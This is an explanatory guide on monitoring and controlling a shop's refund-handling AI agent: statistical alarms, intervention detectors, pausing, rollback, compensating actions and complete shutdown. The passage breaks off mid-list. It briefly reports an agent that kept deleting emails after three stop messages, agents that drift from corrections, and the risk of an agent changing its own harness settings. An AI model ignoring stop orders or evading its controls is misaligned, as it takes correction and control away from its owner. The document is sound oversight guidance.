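For work with no set end, statisticians judge a monitor by two averages. The average time to false alarm is how long the monitor runs when nothing is wrong before it raises an alarm. The average detection delay is how long a real fault lasts before the monitor raises an alarm. Requiring stronger evidence before the same monitor raises an alarm lengthens both.

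The number of false alarms the owner can accept depends on how often real faults occur. At one fault per 100 hours, the rate in the square-root example, the agent has 24 faults in 100 days. The 0.1% monitor raises 96 false alarms in the same period. Even if it catches all 24 faults, only one alarm in five is real.

### Adding up weak evidence

Many odd refunds in a short time are much stronger evidence of a problem than a single one. The CUSUM (cumulative sum) procedure adds up such evidence. Page introduced it in 1954 (*Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features*, 2026).

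Each action gets a score called the log-likelihood ratio. This is the natural logarithm of *p*₁/*p*₀, where *p*₁ is the probability of the observed result if the agent is faulty and *p*₀ is its probability if the agent is working normally. The monitor adds each score to a running sum, never lets the sum fall below zero, and raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold *h*:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + ln(*p*₁(*x*ₜ)/*p*₀(*x*ₜ)))

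Suppose an automatic check compares each action with the order records and flags any mismatch. It flags 2% of a healthy agent's actions and 8% of a faulty agent's. A flag is four times as likely under a fault, so each one adds ln 4, or about 1.39, to the sum. Unflagged actions are slightly more common when the agent is healthy, so each one subtracts about 0.06. The sum usually stays near zero while the agent works normally, and climbs by about 0.05 per action on average once a fault begins.

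*Sequential Change Point Detection for PSK Modulation Switching* (2026), a paper on radio signals, explains why the sum must not fall below zero. Without that floor, the sum would keep falling during normal operation and would have to climb back after a fault began. In the shop, ten normal days would bring the sum to about −330, and it would then take more than six days of faulty actions to return to zero.

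The average gain of 0.05 is the information per action, measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. With a threshold of *h*, the average time to false alarm is at least e^*h* actions, and the detection delay is roughly *h* divided by the information per action. For an average time to false alarm *A* and information *I*, this gives:

delay ≈ ln(*A*)/*I*

If the owner accepts one false alarm per 96,000 actions, or 100 days at 40 actions an hour, the threshold is ln 96,000, or about 11.5. The delay is then 11.5/0.05, or about 230 actions, which takes about six hours. Moustakides proved in 1986 that no detector with the same false-alarm rate has a shorter worst-case delay if the monitor knows both probabilities exactly.

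Because the delay grows with the logarithm of the time between false alarms, making them ten times rarer adds only 46 actions, a little over an hour. A company with fifty agents that wants one false alarm per 100 days across all of them must accept a delay of about 308 actions, or less than eight hours. The 0.1% monitor would give the same company 4,800 false alarms over the same 100 days.

A fault that costs €400 an hour would still cost the shop about €2,300 in the roughly six hours before the alarm. The owner can set a second, lower threshold for a milder response, which might be to hold refunds for an hour at a threshold of 7. By the same formulas, false holds would occur no more than about once a day on average, and the delay would fall to 140 actions, or three and a half hours. For faults that do their damage within minutes, the owner has to rely on spending caps and checks before the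 agent acts.

The figure of 0.05 nats is also doubtful. Most of the 960 daily actions are lookups and drafts, which may look the same whether or not the agent is faulty. Suppose only the 14 daily refunds provide evidence, at 0.5 nats each. One false alarm per 100 days is then one per 1,400 refunds, and the delay is ln 1,400/0.5, or about 14 refunds, which takes a full day.

### What breaks the calculation

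The owner has to describe the fault in advance to calculate *p*₁, and a real fault may be milder or of another kind. Suppose a fault raises the share of flagged actions from 2% to 3% instead of 8%. The sum then keeps falling on average, and only a chance run of flags sets off the alarm. *Many Steps into One* (2026) shows that the detection delay in such cases grows as a power of the time to false alarm rather than as its logarithm. It also corrects Wu and Yang's earlier proof that the delay was infinite.

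For the 3% fault, the delay grows roughly with the square root of the time between false alarms, so making false alarms 100 times rarer makes the delay about ten times longer. For the fault the owner planned for, the same change would add only about 90 actions to the delay. An owner who fears mild faults could run a second sum tuned to them, but this would also cause more false alarms.

Some faults can be seen only when they begin. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies change detection to false statements in a model's text. It cites evidence that detectors identify the first word fragment of a false passage fairly well but do little better than chance on the rest. Similarly, the shop agent's first refund to an ineligible customer may conflict with its notes. If the agent then writes "approved" in the notes, the next refund will be consistent with them and the sum will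 stop rising.

The formula also assumes that each action provides separate evidence, but actions within one wake-up depend on each other. With the shop's threshold, nine flagged actions in a row trigger an alarm, and a single email about an unusual order could produce all nine as the agent looks up the order, the customer and the payment. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests judging each observation against what was likely given the earlier ones. A simpler remedy for the shop is to count at most one flag per customer case.

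The same paper lists reasons the normal rate may change, including a new model, new users and new tools. If the supplier replaces the shop agent's model and the check now flags 5% of harmless actions, the sum drifts upwards and the owner gets a false alarm about once a day. The owner has to measure the rate again after every such change, and until then the old threshold offers little protection.

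In tests on language models, these problems have been severe. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) used CUSUM to monitor conversations in which a model's performance declined. In one study, the decline began with the first turn, so there was no healthy period to use as a baseline. In another, the researchers tuned a CUSUM rule on GPT-4o-mini and applied it unchanged to two other models. It detected 6 of 18 drifting conversations with one model and 1 of 18 with the other. A simpler threshold rule detected 11 and 16, but also raised alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 stable conversations.

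The shop owner should therefore treat six hours as a best case and test the monitor by replaying old logs with known faults added. The replay would also show whether the check flags 2% of normal actions or, say, 6%.

### Tests that stay valid however often one looks

CUSUM controls how often false alarms occur. An owner may instead want to limit the chance of ever interrupting a good piece of work. A standard significance test can't do this if the monitor repeats it after every action, because each repeat is another chance of a false alarm.

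A monitor can limit false alarms by tracking the wealth of an imaginary gambler who starts with €1 and bets, action by action, that the run will fail. If the run is going well, the odds are fair, so the gambler's expected wealth never rises above €1. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching €100 is then at most 1%. To keep the false-alarm probability at most α, the monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α. This limit holds whether the monitor checks once or after every action.

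*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to agents. It starts with a verifier, a model that scores each step of a run. After each step, it divides the probability of seeing the scores so far in a failing run by the probability of seeing them in a successful run. If those probabilities were exact, this ratio would accumulate evidence against a failing run faster, on average, than any other valid bet.

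Nobody knows the probabilities exactly, so the researchers estimate them from past runs with known outcomes. To allow for errors in the estimate, they set the threshold using the highest value the ratio reached in each of a separate group of successful runs. By their formula, an owner who wants a false-alarm rate below 1% with 95% confidence needs at least 299 successful runs. The shop agent completes that many wake-ups in just over six days, but someone would have to judge whether each one was correct.

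Across six datasets and three agents, the method controlled false alarms better than thresholds on the verifier's scores alone, and it detected more failing runs. On one dataset, it kept up to 90% of the agent's accuracy while using 80% of the tokens.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, extend this line of work by learning the monitor itself. Their monitor consists of readable rules joined by "or", each of which combines simple conditions joined by "and". For example, a rule might apply when the agent repeats an earlier action and the tool call fails. If *X* is 1 when any rule applies and 0 otherwise, the evidence *E* changes at each step as follows:

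*E*ₜ = *E*ₜ₋₁ · e^(λ*X*ₜ)/(1 − *p* + *p*·e^λ)

Here *p* is a reference rate, set between the rates at which the rules apply in successful and failing runs, and λ is the size of the bet. In the experiment, *p* was 0.78 and λ was about 0.33, so each step on which a rule applied raised the evidence by about 6.5%, and each step on which none applied cut it by about 23%. With α at 1%, the threshold was 100, which took the monitor at least 73 steps to reach.

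The researchers tested the method on 300 tasks that require an agent to fix bugs in open-source software. They used 180 runs to learn the rules and 120 to evaluate them. The search chose seven rules from combinations of 5,356 conditions. The resulting monitor stopped 29 of the 98 failing runs and 3 of the 22 successful ones, and saved 34% of the tokens.

Achieving these savings meant losing about one in seven of the successful runs. That share is higher than α suggests because the guarantee also allows for successful runs that look like failures, with that allowance set at 10%. With only 22 successful runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 35%. The agent also failed most of its tasks, so stopping it did little harm. If the shop agent handles nearly every wake-up correctly, a 14% false-alarm rate would mean interrupting about six good ones a day.

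The guarantees also require future runs to resemble past ones, which may no longer hold after a change of model, and they cover only runs of limited length. The limit in *Learn then Bet* was 500 steps, which the shop agent takes in about 12 hours. If the owner starts a new test at every wake-up with α at 1%, false alarms add up again, to about one every two days. If a single test runs for months instead, the gambler loses almost everything while the agent works well and has too little left to signal a later fault. CUSUM avoids this by resetting at zero, so it is better suited to ongoing duties, while the always-valid tests suit work with a beginning and an end, such as one customer's complaint.

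### Three detectors that talk back to the agent

Even a good statistical alarm may come too late for a single task. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1,184 failed runs by agents that work through typed commands. In half of the runs, the agent had made its decisive error by step 7 and was beyond recovery around step 12, but the first visible failure came around step 16. Monitors that saw only the run so far detected less than 9% of failures before recovery became impossible.

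Zhao, Li and their co-authors therefore built HiSentinel, which uses a small language model to check each action before it runs. The model can allow the action, redirect the agent with a suggestion, or impose a hard pause until a person supplies missing information or permission. The hard pause resembles the one in OpenAI's trajectory monitor, but HiSentinel is meant to help the agent finish its task, so it allows imperfect actions from which the agent can probably recover.

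In training, a larger "teacher" model uses recorded runs, including what happened after each action, to label whether someone should have intervened. The small model learns to predict those labels from only the earlier context and the proposed action. With the small model monitoring it, the coding agent Qwen3-Coder solved 22 of 50 programming tasks, up from 15. On 100 tasks with important details missing, the agent solved 33, up from 23.

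HiSentinel stepped in 242 times on the 50 tasks, and the researchers rated 109 of these interventions beneficial, 106 neutral and 27 harmful. Versions with fewer false alarms solved fewer tasks because they also missed more errors. An agent can sometimes ignore mistaken advice, but a missed error takes effect. The gain is fragile, since the number of solved tasks fell from 22 to 18 when the researchers reused stored calculations to save computing, a change that should not have affected any decision.

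*AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a run that has already failed. It links the run's steps in a graph showing which earlier results each decision relied on, finds the likely source of the failure, and writes guidance for the next attempt. During that attempt, it looks for repeated calls, departures from the task and missing corrective actions. It waits between reminders and stops once the agent has completed the expected corrections.

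The reminders are necessary because agents soon stop following the guidance. When the researchers gave it only at the start, 99% of runs complied at first, 71% at the fifth tool call and fewer than half at the thirteenth. A correction the shop owner sends at the beginning of a wake-up could therefore lose its effect before the wake-up ends.

The tests used simulated customer service in retail, air travel and banking, so they are closer to the shop's work than the coding tests are. Of 123 failed tasks, AgentTether repaired 85 within three further attempts. Retrying alone repaired 53, and telling the agent about its failure without diagnosing the cause repaired only 48. Most of AgentTether's advantage came from the harder banking tasks. In retail, it repaired 25 of 26 tasks, while simple retries repaired 23.

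The method also depends on a benchmark that shows when a run has failed and on a clean state for the next attempt. A shop has neither, and once it has paid a refund, for example, it can't go back to the state before the payment and try again.

Two of these studies counted the tasks that an intervention method rescued and those it spoiled, compared with the same agent without it:

| Method | Tasks | Rescued | Spoiled |
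|---|---|---|---|
| HiSentinel | 50 coding tasks | 8 | 1 |
| Advice after every five steps (SWE-PRM) | 50 coding tasks | 1 | 6 |
| AgentTether's reminders, added to its guidance | 83 failed banking tasks | 13 | 3 |

SWE-PRM intervened 284 times, more often than HiSentinel, but the researchers rated only three of its interventions as beneficial. AgentTether averaged 29 interventions on each banking task it spoiled and 11 on each task it rescued. Repeated warnings around a necessary step sometimes made the agent revise its plan instead of taking the step. The shop's monitor should therefore give the same warning only once or twice before referring the case to the owner.

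*Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from ordinary work. It describes an observer, also called Wink, for coding agents at Meta. At fixed intervals, a language model reads the run so far and looks for departures from instructions, loops and repeated tool errors. The researchers had found at least one of these problems in 29% of about 42,800 runs. If Wink detects a problem, it adds a correction, hidden from the user, to the agent's context. The agent keeps working while Wink reads, so an action may already have taken effect when the correction arrives.

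For 15 days, Meta randomly split its users' traffic into two equal groups and ran Wink in one. Another language model then judged whether agents had recovered, meaning the problem did not return within 15 steps and the work moved forward. It counted recovery in 91% of runs with one intervention and 79% of runs with several.

The differences between the two groups were smaller. With Wink, tool-call failures fell from 5.29% to 5.07%, engineers intervened 4.2% less often per session, and token use fell by 5.3%. These figures include sessions without problems, so they understate the benefit where Wink stepped in. The recovery rates overstate that benefit because they include agents that would have recovered anyway. Nanda and her co-authors say that some agents had already recovered when a late correction arrived. In a separate experiment, Wink found problems in 18.6% of its checks when it only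 monitored agents and in 15.1% when it also corrected them. That reduction of about a fifth is a better estimate of Wink's effect than the 91% recovery rate.

Wink's modest results are still valuable because there is much less evidence from real work than from controlled tests, according to *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, a survey of 355 papers (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026). An observer like Wink could help the shop agent out of a loop, but it would be the wrong tool for refunds because the money could go out before the observer finished reading.

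### Three people and 56 actions

Training a detector on human judgments requires people to agree about when to intervene. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, Modgil (2026) tested this agreement using a recorded run in which a coding agent took 56 actions to fix a bug. Three trained annotators worked separately with the same written criteria. For each action, they marked whether someone should pause the agent, make it reconsider its approach, or make it clarify what it did not understand.

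One annotator marked 8 actions, another 6 and the third 15. Together they marked 23 different actions, but only six got two votes and none got three. Modgil measured their agreement on where to intervene with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. It was 0.047, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

This very small study had one run, which can't show how much people disagree in general. The task was also hard to specify. One annotator first marked 53 of the 56 actions for clarification, and Modgil discarded that attempt and asked for another with clearer instructions. Shop owners might agree more readily about a €300 refund without an order number than programmers do about a colleague's detour. Still, the result is a good reason to distrust a detector whose accuracy depends on one person's labels.

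Modgil also tested automatic triggers, including one based on a simulated level of "frustration". Across five runs, the level rose past its threshold and stayed above it, so the trigger fired on 39% to 80% of all actions. The original paper's explanation was that the agents accumulated frustration faster than they recovered.

A published erratum withdraws that explanation. The part of the software that should have reduced frustration over time never ran during the replays, and the observing software had no way to register recovery. None of the 221 signals it sent in those runs lowered frustration, although a search of the text found language suggesting recovery on 21 of 218 steps. The trigger's firing rates are still valid measurements of that software, but they don't show that agents fail to recover. The erratum doesn't change the annotators' results, because the annotators did not use the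 software.

In CUSUM, normal actions lower the sum. If a monitor's score can only rise, every agent that runs long enough will eventually trigger an alarm that never clears. The shop owner can test for this by running the monitor on a normal week of records that includes one bad hour and checking that the score comes back down afterward.

### Judging interventions by their results

Judging by outcomes avoids part of the disagreement. In a coding test, the final program passes or fails regardless of what three annotators think of action 33. *E-valuator* and *Learn then Bet* both learn from such results. The agent in Modgil's study eventually fixed its bug, so an outcome-based method would probably count the run as needing no intervention.

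But a final result doesn't show which intervention would have improved it. Zhao, Li and their co-authors acknowledge that each recorded run has only one continuation, so nobody observes what would have happened if someone had stepped in at a given step. Their training labels are therefore still judgments, which GPT-5.5 made with knowledge of what followed and under human-written guidelines. Human reviewers rejected 25.3% of the proposed interventions.

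A random comparison like Wink's avoids this problem because it measures whether stepping in helps on average, without requiring anyone to agree on the right moment. The shop owner could do the same with small refunds by holding a random half of those the monitor flags, letting the rest through, and comparing the results a month later. Letting a suspicious €2,000 refund through for the sake of the experiment would be irresponsible. The comparison would also be slow, because a shop with one alarm a day collects only about 15 cases per group in a month. Meta had thousands of developers on its platform when it measured a difference of about 4%.

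The owner also has to choose the right outcome to measure. If the owner counts closed complaints, an intervention that stops an unjustified refund looks like a failure, because the customer stays angry. Losses and wrongly refused refunds would be better measures, but the owner finds some losses only weeks later, when comparing the accounts.

The owner can judge a single alarm the same way as a check before an action, by weighing the expected loss against the cost of stepping in. If one alarm in five is real and a wrong refund costs €80, letting a flagged refund through costs €16 on average. A minute of the owner's time to check it costs 50 cents, so holding the refund is justified even though the alarm is probably false. The same evidence wouldn't justify stopping the whole agent overnight, because every customer would be left without an answer until morning.

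## Pausing, redirecting and undoing work

Between holding a single refund and shutting the agent down overnight, the owner has several other options. This table orders them roughly by force and leaves out a final stop:

| Intervention | Example | When it takes effect | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add information | "The courier is on strike this week" | At the next model call, if the model acts on it | Everything the agent has already done |
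| Change the instruction | "Replace late parcels, don't refund them" | At the next model call, if the model acts on it | Work done under the old instruction, and often its wording in the notes |
| Slow down | Two refunds an hour instead of ten | At the next refund | The error itself, and a queue of customers |
| Require approval | The owner confirms every refund | At the next proposed refund | Requests that go out of date while they wait |
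| Pause | No model calls and no tool calls | When the current action ends | Half-finished cases and working passwords |
| Restore an earlier state | Load the notes saved at 13:30 | At the next run | Sent emails and paid refunds |

An added fact or a new instruction works only if the model acts on it. The harness enforces the other four interventions, so they work even when the model has misunderstood its job, as long as the agent can't change the harness's settings.

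Pausing an agent is sometimes a better first step than correcting its instructions, even though correction is milder, because the owner can pause it without knowing what went wrong. If the agent is making five wrong €80 refunds an hour, spending ten minutes reading its notes costs about €67 while it runs and almost nothing while it is paused.

### How a message reaches the agent

A language model receives its input at the start of a call and can't take in anything new until the next one. If the owner writes at 14:03 while the agent is waiting for a slow database search, the message stays in the harness until the search ends and the harness builds the next input. To give the model a message while it is reasoning, the software has to interrupt it. The experiments in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) stop the model at a chosen point and insert a message. The model then continues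 from the original question, its unfinished reasoning and the new text.

Apodex (2026) describes a channel for such messages in Apodex 1.1, a system in which a coordinating agent can divide work among other agents. Each run has its own queue, where a user can add a message and edit or withdraw it before delivery. The harness normally empties the queue before the next model call and confirms delivery only once the message is in the history that the model reads. The shop owner would need the same confirmation, because "sent" on a phone may mean only that the message has reached a server.

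A coordinator that is waiting for reports from other agents makes no model calls, so a message sent to it could go unread until the slowest agent finishes. Apodex's harness can wake the coordinator while the others keep working. It can also block the coordinator from delegating work or publishing results until it has revised a plan that the user rejected.

Each new message that the harness accepts renews the run's time limit, so that the agent has enough time for the extra request. Writing to the agent during a faulty run would therefore extend that run. Owners who rely on the time limit to end faulty runs should set a second limit that messages can't renew.

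An agent may not comply with a stop message even when it receives one. Summer Yue's agent went on deleting emails after three messages telling it to stop. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents adapt to a changed request in the middle of a task, using 165 web tasks such as finding products in an online shop. The user's first request was incomplete, wrong or too restrictive. The user corrected it after the agent had taken 60% as many actions as it took in an earlier run without the correction.

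When the correction added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 91 of the 165 tasks (55%), compared with 22 when it never received the correction. Mistral Large 3, the weakest of the six models, completed about 23%. Most of the successes came within ten actions of the correction.

Opus may have understood some of the messages in the 45% of cases where it failed, because agents also fail web tasks that they have understood. The study can't separate these failures from ignored messages, because its comparison runs never received the missing information. Its models also date from 2025, and no message told the agent to stop. The results are still a good reason to check the agent's next few actions after a correction. If the owner has told the shop agent to replace late parcels, the next complaint about a late parcel will show whether the agent understood.

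The old instruction should also disappear from the agent's notes. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro et al., 2026) tested memory systems over 50 to 200 sessions and checked whether agents answered with a value the user had since replaced. It found that questions about a value's history, such as how often it had changed, became much harder as updates accumulated, even when the model had the full history in its context. This is another reason to keep old refund limits in the log, where the agent doesn't see them.

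### Pausing safely

To pause an agent, the harness stops calling the model and running its tools. The model doesn't have to agree. But if the harness simply ends the process while a refund is under way, nobody will know whether the payment went through. A safe pause has five steps:

1. The harness stops accepting timers and events, so that the 14:30 heartbeat doesn't start a new run.
2. It lets the current action finish, or cancels it if the tool allows this, and records the result.
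3. It saves a checkpoint with the context, the notes, the open cases and any actions still waiting in a queue.
4. It releases locks. If the agent has reserved a customer's case, for instance, the owner or another instance must be able to take it over.
5. It records who paused the agent, when and why, and what has to change before it resumes.

Apodex's harness pauses between turns instead of interrupting one. As a first deadline approaches, it prompts the agent to pull its findings together, and a final model call without tools then turns them into a partial result. The harness forcibly cancels the run only as a last resort.

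Completed files and findings survive a pause, but Apodex says its harness doesn't save the task list together with the files and isn't currently designed to recover after the process restarts. A shop that pauses its agent on Friday needs the checkpoint in the third step because the server may restart before Monday.

### When nobody knows whether an action went through

A lost acknowledgment occurs when a service carries out a request but its confirmation never arrives. This can happen when a connection breaks or when an owner kills the agent's process before the confirmation arrives. If the agent then retries the request, it may repeat the action, such as paying a customer twice.

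Ding and colleagues found that researchers had proposed ways to roll agents back but had almost never measured how well these worked, and found no shared benchmark for recovery. In October 2026, Sah, Sah and colleagues published one such test, *UndoBench*. They ran each task twice under the same conditions, once normally and once with a single fault, and counted how many of the tasks that succeeded in the normal run also succeeded with the fault. A separate monitor counted the changes each service actually made.

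Agents running on two small open models succeeded in 84% of normal runs across 12 tasks. When confirmation of an action was lost, they recovered in only 47% of the cases they could otherwise handle. The stronger models Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 did no better, succeeding in 79% of normal runs but recovering in only 21% of cases when the harness simply retried. These retries duplicated payments, messages or other changes in 58% of trials.

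The timing of the fault made a large difference. These are the recovery rates of Gemini and GLM on four tasks that involve several steps:

| Method | Fault before any change | Fault midway | Change made, confirmation lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Retry with an idempotency key | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check what happened, then retry | 77% | 26% | 75% |

An idempotency key is a code that identifies a request so that a service can recognise and ignore repeats. The keys made little difference in these four tasks because none of the services could recognise them. When Sah and colleagues gave all 12 services that ability, the two models recovered from lost confirmations in 97% of cases and made no duplicate changes. The shop owner should therefore ask whether the payment service supports such keys before writing instructions about careful retries.

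Faults midway through a task are harder to repair. All the successes in the middle column came from one task, in which the agent could see that a new service was already running and go on to the next step. In another task, the interrupted program had left behind a lock file that made every later attempt fail. Checking what happened is therefore not enough if the agent has no permitted way to repair the damage.

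The test used imitation services, only 12 tasks and one fault at a time, so the percentages won't carry over to a real shop. Keys that every service recognises would probably still have an advantage there, because their advantage in the test was so large.

### Waiting for approval, and starting again

A request for approval pauses one action while the rest of the agent's work continues. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes a function, `waitForApproval()`, that stores the task at the point where it needs a decision. The task can wait for months or years, and no agent has to run in the meantime. When someone approves the request, the task continues from that point.

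In Cloudflare's example, an employee submits an expense claim. The software checks that the amount is above zero, then waits up to seven days for a decision. The guide also shows how to schedule a reminder after four hours and refer the claim to a manager after 24. If nobody responds in time, the developer can have the software reject the claim or send it to someone else. If nobody responds to a refund request, the software should withhold the payment and tell the customer that the shop is still deciding.

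The example processes the payment directly after approval, without checking the claim again. That is fine for a demonstration, but risky after a long wait. Suppose the shop agent requests approval for a €300 refund in March and the owner approves it in June. By then, a colleague may have sent the customer a replacement, or the owner may have lowered the refund limit. Before the harness releases the payment, it should look up the order again and confirm that the agent still has permission to make the refund. It should also tie the approval to the exact amount and recipient, and request approval again if either has changed.

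When an agent resumes after a pause, it needs the same checks for all its open cases, and its standing instructions and model version need to be compared with those in the checkpoint. After a three-day pause, it also shouldn't run all 144 missed heartbeats, because doing so in quick succession would exceed any hourly spending limit. One run that reads the current mailbox is enough.

### What a checkpoint can restore

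In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much returning to an earlier state helps an agent. Their system saves the agent's context and working files together at each model call. An agent that gets stuck can go back to an earlier point of its choice and keep a short summary of what it tried. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 88% of 82 long engineering tasks with this system, and on 62% when it could only continue from where it was.

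The researchers then removed one part of the system at a time:

| What the system restored or kept | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Context, files and a summary of the failed attempt | 87.8% |
| Context and summary, but not the files | 43.9% |
| Files and summary, but not the context | 65.9% |
| Context and files, but no summary | 51.2% |
| Nothing (the agent continues) | 62.2% |

Restoring the context without the files was worse than restoring nothing. The agent's context then described the earlier versions of the files, while the files themselves still contained all the later changes. This matters for the shop because the owner can restore the agent's notes, but not the bank account or the customers' mailboxes. Zhuang and colleagues say their system can't undo network requests or calls to outside services. Their system also relied on a test program that showed the agent which requirement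 it had failed, and a shop has no such program.

Even when everything rolls back, the summary can mislead the agent. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) points out that statements about the abandoned attempt may no longer be true after the rollback. For example, the note "the price list is fixed" becomes false if the rollback restores a price list from before the fix.

Engineers knew the limits of rollback long before language models. In *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (2002), Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues observe that a printer can't take back a printed character and a cash machine can't recover the money it has dispensed. A system must therefore make sure, before it sends output to the outside world, that it can recover the state from which the output is sent. They call this the output commit problem.

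The shop's harness should therefore write "refund €80 for order 1182" to storage, with the key, before it contacts the payment service. If a crash follows, the harness will find this entry and can check with the payment service whether the refund went through. It should also save each incoming email before the agent reads it, since the customer won't send it again.

A system can also use logs to repeat an agent's run exactly up to a chosen point, but only if it has saved every unpredictable event, including the model's outputs. AgentRewind takes earlier model outputs and tool results from its log instead of producing them again, so going back doesn't resend old requests.

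When several agents exchange messages, restoring one of them can force others to go back too. Suppose the shop runs two instances before Christmas, and the first sends the second a message that it has taken over a complaint. If the owner then restores the first to a state from before it took over the complaint, the first has no record of it, but the second still has it recorded as being handled. With more instances, restoring the second may affect a third, and in the worst case every process returns to its starting point. Elnozahy and colleagues call this the domino effect. The owner can avoid it by saving checkpoints of all instances together, so that they form one consistent state.

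### A mistaken batch of refunds

Suppose a supplier emails the shop at 13:40 on a Friday to recall one model of lamp. At 14:00 the agent misreads the email and writes in its notes that the supplier has recalled all lamps. Over the next three wake-ups it refunds 12 customers €80 each, or €960, and emails each of them. The owner notices at 15:20 and pauses the agent.

The owner first restores the checkpoint from 13:30, which removes the false note. The refunds and emails have still gone out, but the restored files list the 12 orders as not refunded. The files also lack records of the genuine cases the agent has handled since 13:30, so the agent may answer those customers twice. The supplier's email is still in the mailbox, and the agent may misread it again at the next wake-up. Before the agent resumes, the owner has to import the afternoon's payments and sent emails and add a note that says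 which lamp the recall covers.

Restoring the files doesn't recover any money, so the owner also needs compensating actions, which are new actions that offset earlier ones. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) introduced them for database operations that take too long to run as a single unit. A saga splits such an operation into smaller transactions. The system guarantees that either all of them finish or compensating transactions offset the ones that did.

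At 15:20 the payment service may still list seven of the 12 refunds as pending. The owner cancels these and saves €560. The other five customers already have their money, but if three of them agree to return it, the shop recovers another €240 and loses €160. All 12 receive a second email that corrects the first, and some will be annoyed.

Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990) explain in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* that compensation leads to a consistent state, which may differ from the one that would have existed without the mistake. In their example, a customer returns goods to a shop. The shop has to decide whether to give a refund or store credit, whether to cancel the replacement stock it ordered because of the sale, and whether to keep the customer on its mailing list. Software can't work out these choices from the original transaction alone, so someone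 has to set the policy.

They also argue that a compensating transaction, once started, must run to completion. A crash may force the harness to repeat it, so it must be safe to run twice. The documentation for Restate, software for running multi-step services, explicitly requires this. For example, if the harness resends the cancellation of an €80 refund after a crash, the customer must not pay back €160.

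If the harness had held the refunds for two hours, all 12 and their emails would still have been waiting at 15:20, and the owner could have deleted them before any customer knew, without losing anything. The harness must hold each email with its refund, because otherwise the agent would announce payments that never arrive. The agent should also record the refunds in its notes as "queued" instead of "refunded". Some outside services similarly let software reserve something first and confirm or cancel it later. According to Restate, such services usually cancel the reservation themselves after a timeout, so a crash leaves nothing to clean up.

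The best length for the hold depends on how quickly the owner can react. If the owner checks every *T* hours and takes *w* hours to respond, a mistake made just after a check can wait *T* + *w* hours before the owner cancels it. A hold of that length therefore catches every mistake that the checks can detect. A shorter hold of *H* hours catches a fraction (*H* − *w*)/*T* of them, as long as *H* exceeds *w*. With hourly checks and an hour to respond, a two-hour hold catches all of them and a 90-minute hold catches half.

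If the only warning comes from a statistical monitor that takes six hours to detect a problem, a two-hour hold will release most of the wrong refunds before the alarm. At night the hold has to last until the owner is awake. Customers will barely notice a two-hour delay in a card refund, which often takes days to arrive. They are more likely to notice a two-hour delay in every reply, so the owner might hold only emails that promise money or admit fault.

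### Planned restarts

Problems can build up gradually in a program that runs for months, even without any single mistake. It may hold on to memory it no longer needs, leave files locked or fill the disk with temporary data. In *Software rejuvenation* (1995), Huang, Kintala and colleagues proposed stopping such programs in an orderly way and restarting them in a clean state before they fail. A server should restart when it is least busy, and a long calculation can resume from a checkpoint. They tried the method at AT&T, including on a system that collects billing data. *Minimizing Completion Time of a Program by Checkpointing and Rejuvenation*, by Garg, Huang and colleagues, combines checkpoints to recover from failures with restarts to prevent them.

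Huang and colleagues derive conditions under which a restart is also worth its cost. Suppose a planned restart at 04:00 costs the shop €1 in delayed work and a crash on a busy afternoon costs it €60. Restarting every night then saves money if it prevents more than one crash every 60 days. It can prevent crashes only if they become more likely the longer the program runs. If crashes happen at random, a freshly restarted agent is as likely to crash as one that has been running for a long time.

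Restarting an agent clears its running process and, if the harness starts a new session, its context window. This helps if old emails have filled the context or a background program is stuck. It doesn't fix the faults that Zhu and colleagues studied, because those come from the saved memory, which the agent reloads. In their tests, memory systems lost details as they rewrote their notes, and similar entries crowded out the right one. Replacing the model that maintained a memory also caused the loss of facts that the memory had previously kept, although systems that search stored text were barely affected.

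Their method of diagnosis can help the owner choose a repair. If the agent gets a customer's agreement wrong, the owner first gives the model the relevant saved note directly. If the answer is now right, the agent's search had failed to find the note. If it is still wrong, the owner supplies the original emails. If that corrects the answer, the note was missing necessary information. Otherwise, the model is misusing information it has. Restarting the agent would not fix any of these problems.

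A restart also erases anything that exists only in the process or the context, such as an unsaved chat request to be lenient during the courier strike. It erases any reasoning the harness hasn't logged too, which may be the only evidence of why the agent made a strange decision the evening before.

Starting the work itself again from the beginning can set it back even more. When Zhuang and colleagues tested this on a set of programming tasks, agents that started over with notes on their earlier attempts completed 71% of the tasks, while agents that continued completed 79%. One agent started over 26 times and never completed its task. Each restart recovered some files that the agent had damaged but discarded the repairs it had finished.

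## Making a stop complete and lasting

The files that let an agent resume after a planned restart can also bring it back when its owner meant to end it permanently. If the shop owner ends the agent's process at 15:20, the timer starts a new one at 15:30 with the same notes, passwords and list of refunds to make.

Ending the process also doesn't recall work the agent has already handed to another system. Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* gives the example of a payment instruction. Stopping the agent may not cancel the payment, so the business has to find out whether the payment has gone through and whether anyone can still stop it.

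### What to halt, and in what order

A pause lets the current action finish first. A full stop starts with the agent's permissions and has four steps:

1. **Permissions.** The owner cancels the agent's passwords and access keys at the payment service, the mailbox and the model supplier, and ends any sessions that are already logged in. This comes first because it affects every copy of the agent that uses those credentials, including copies the owner doesn't know about. Deleting the password from the agent's own settings would affect only one copy.
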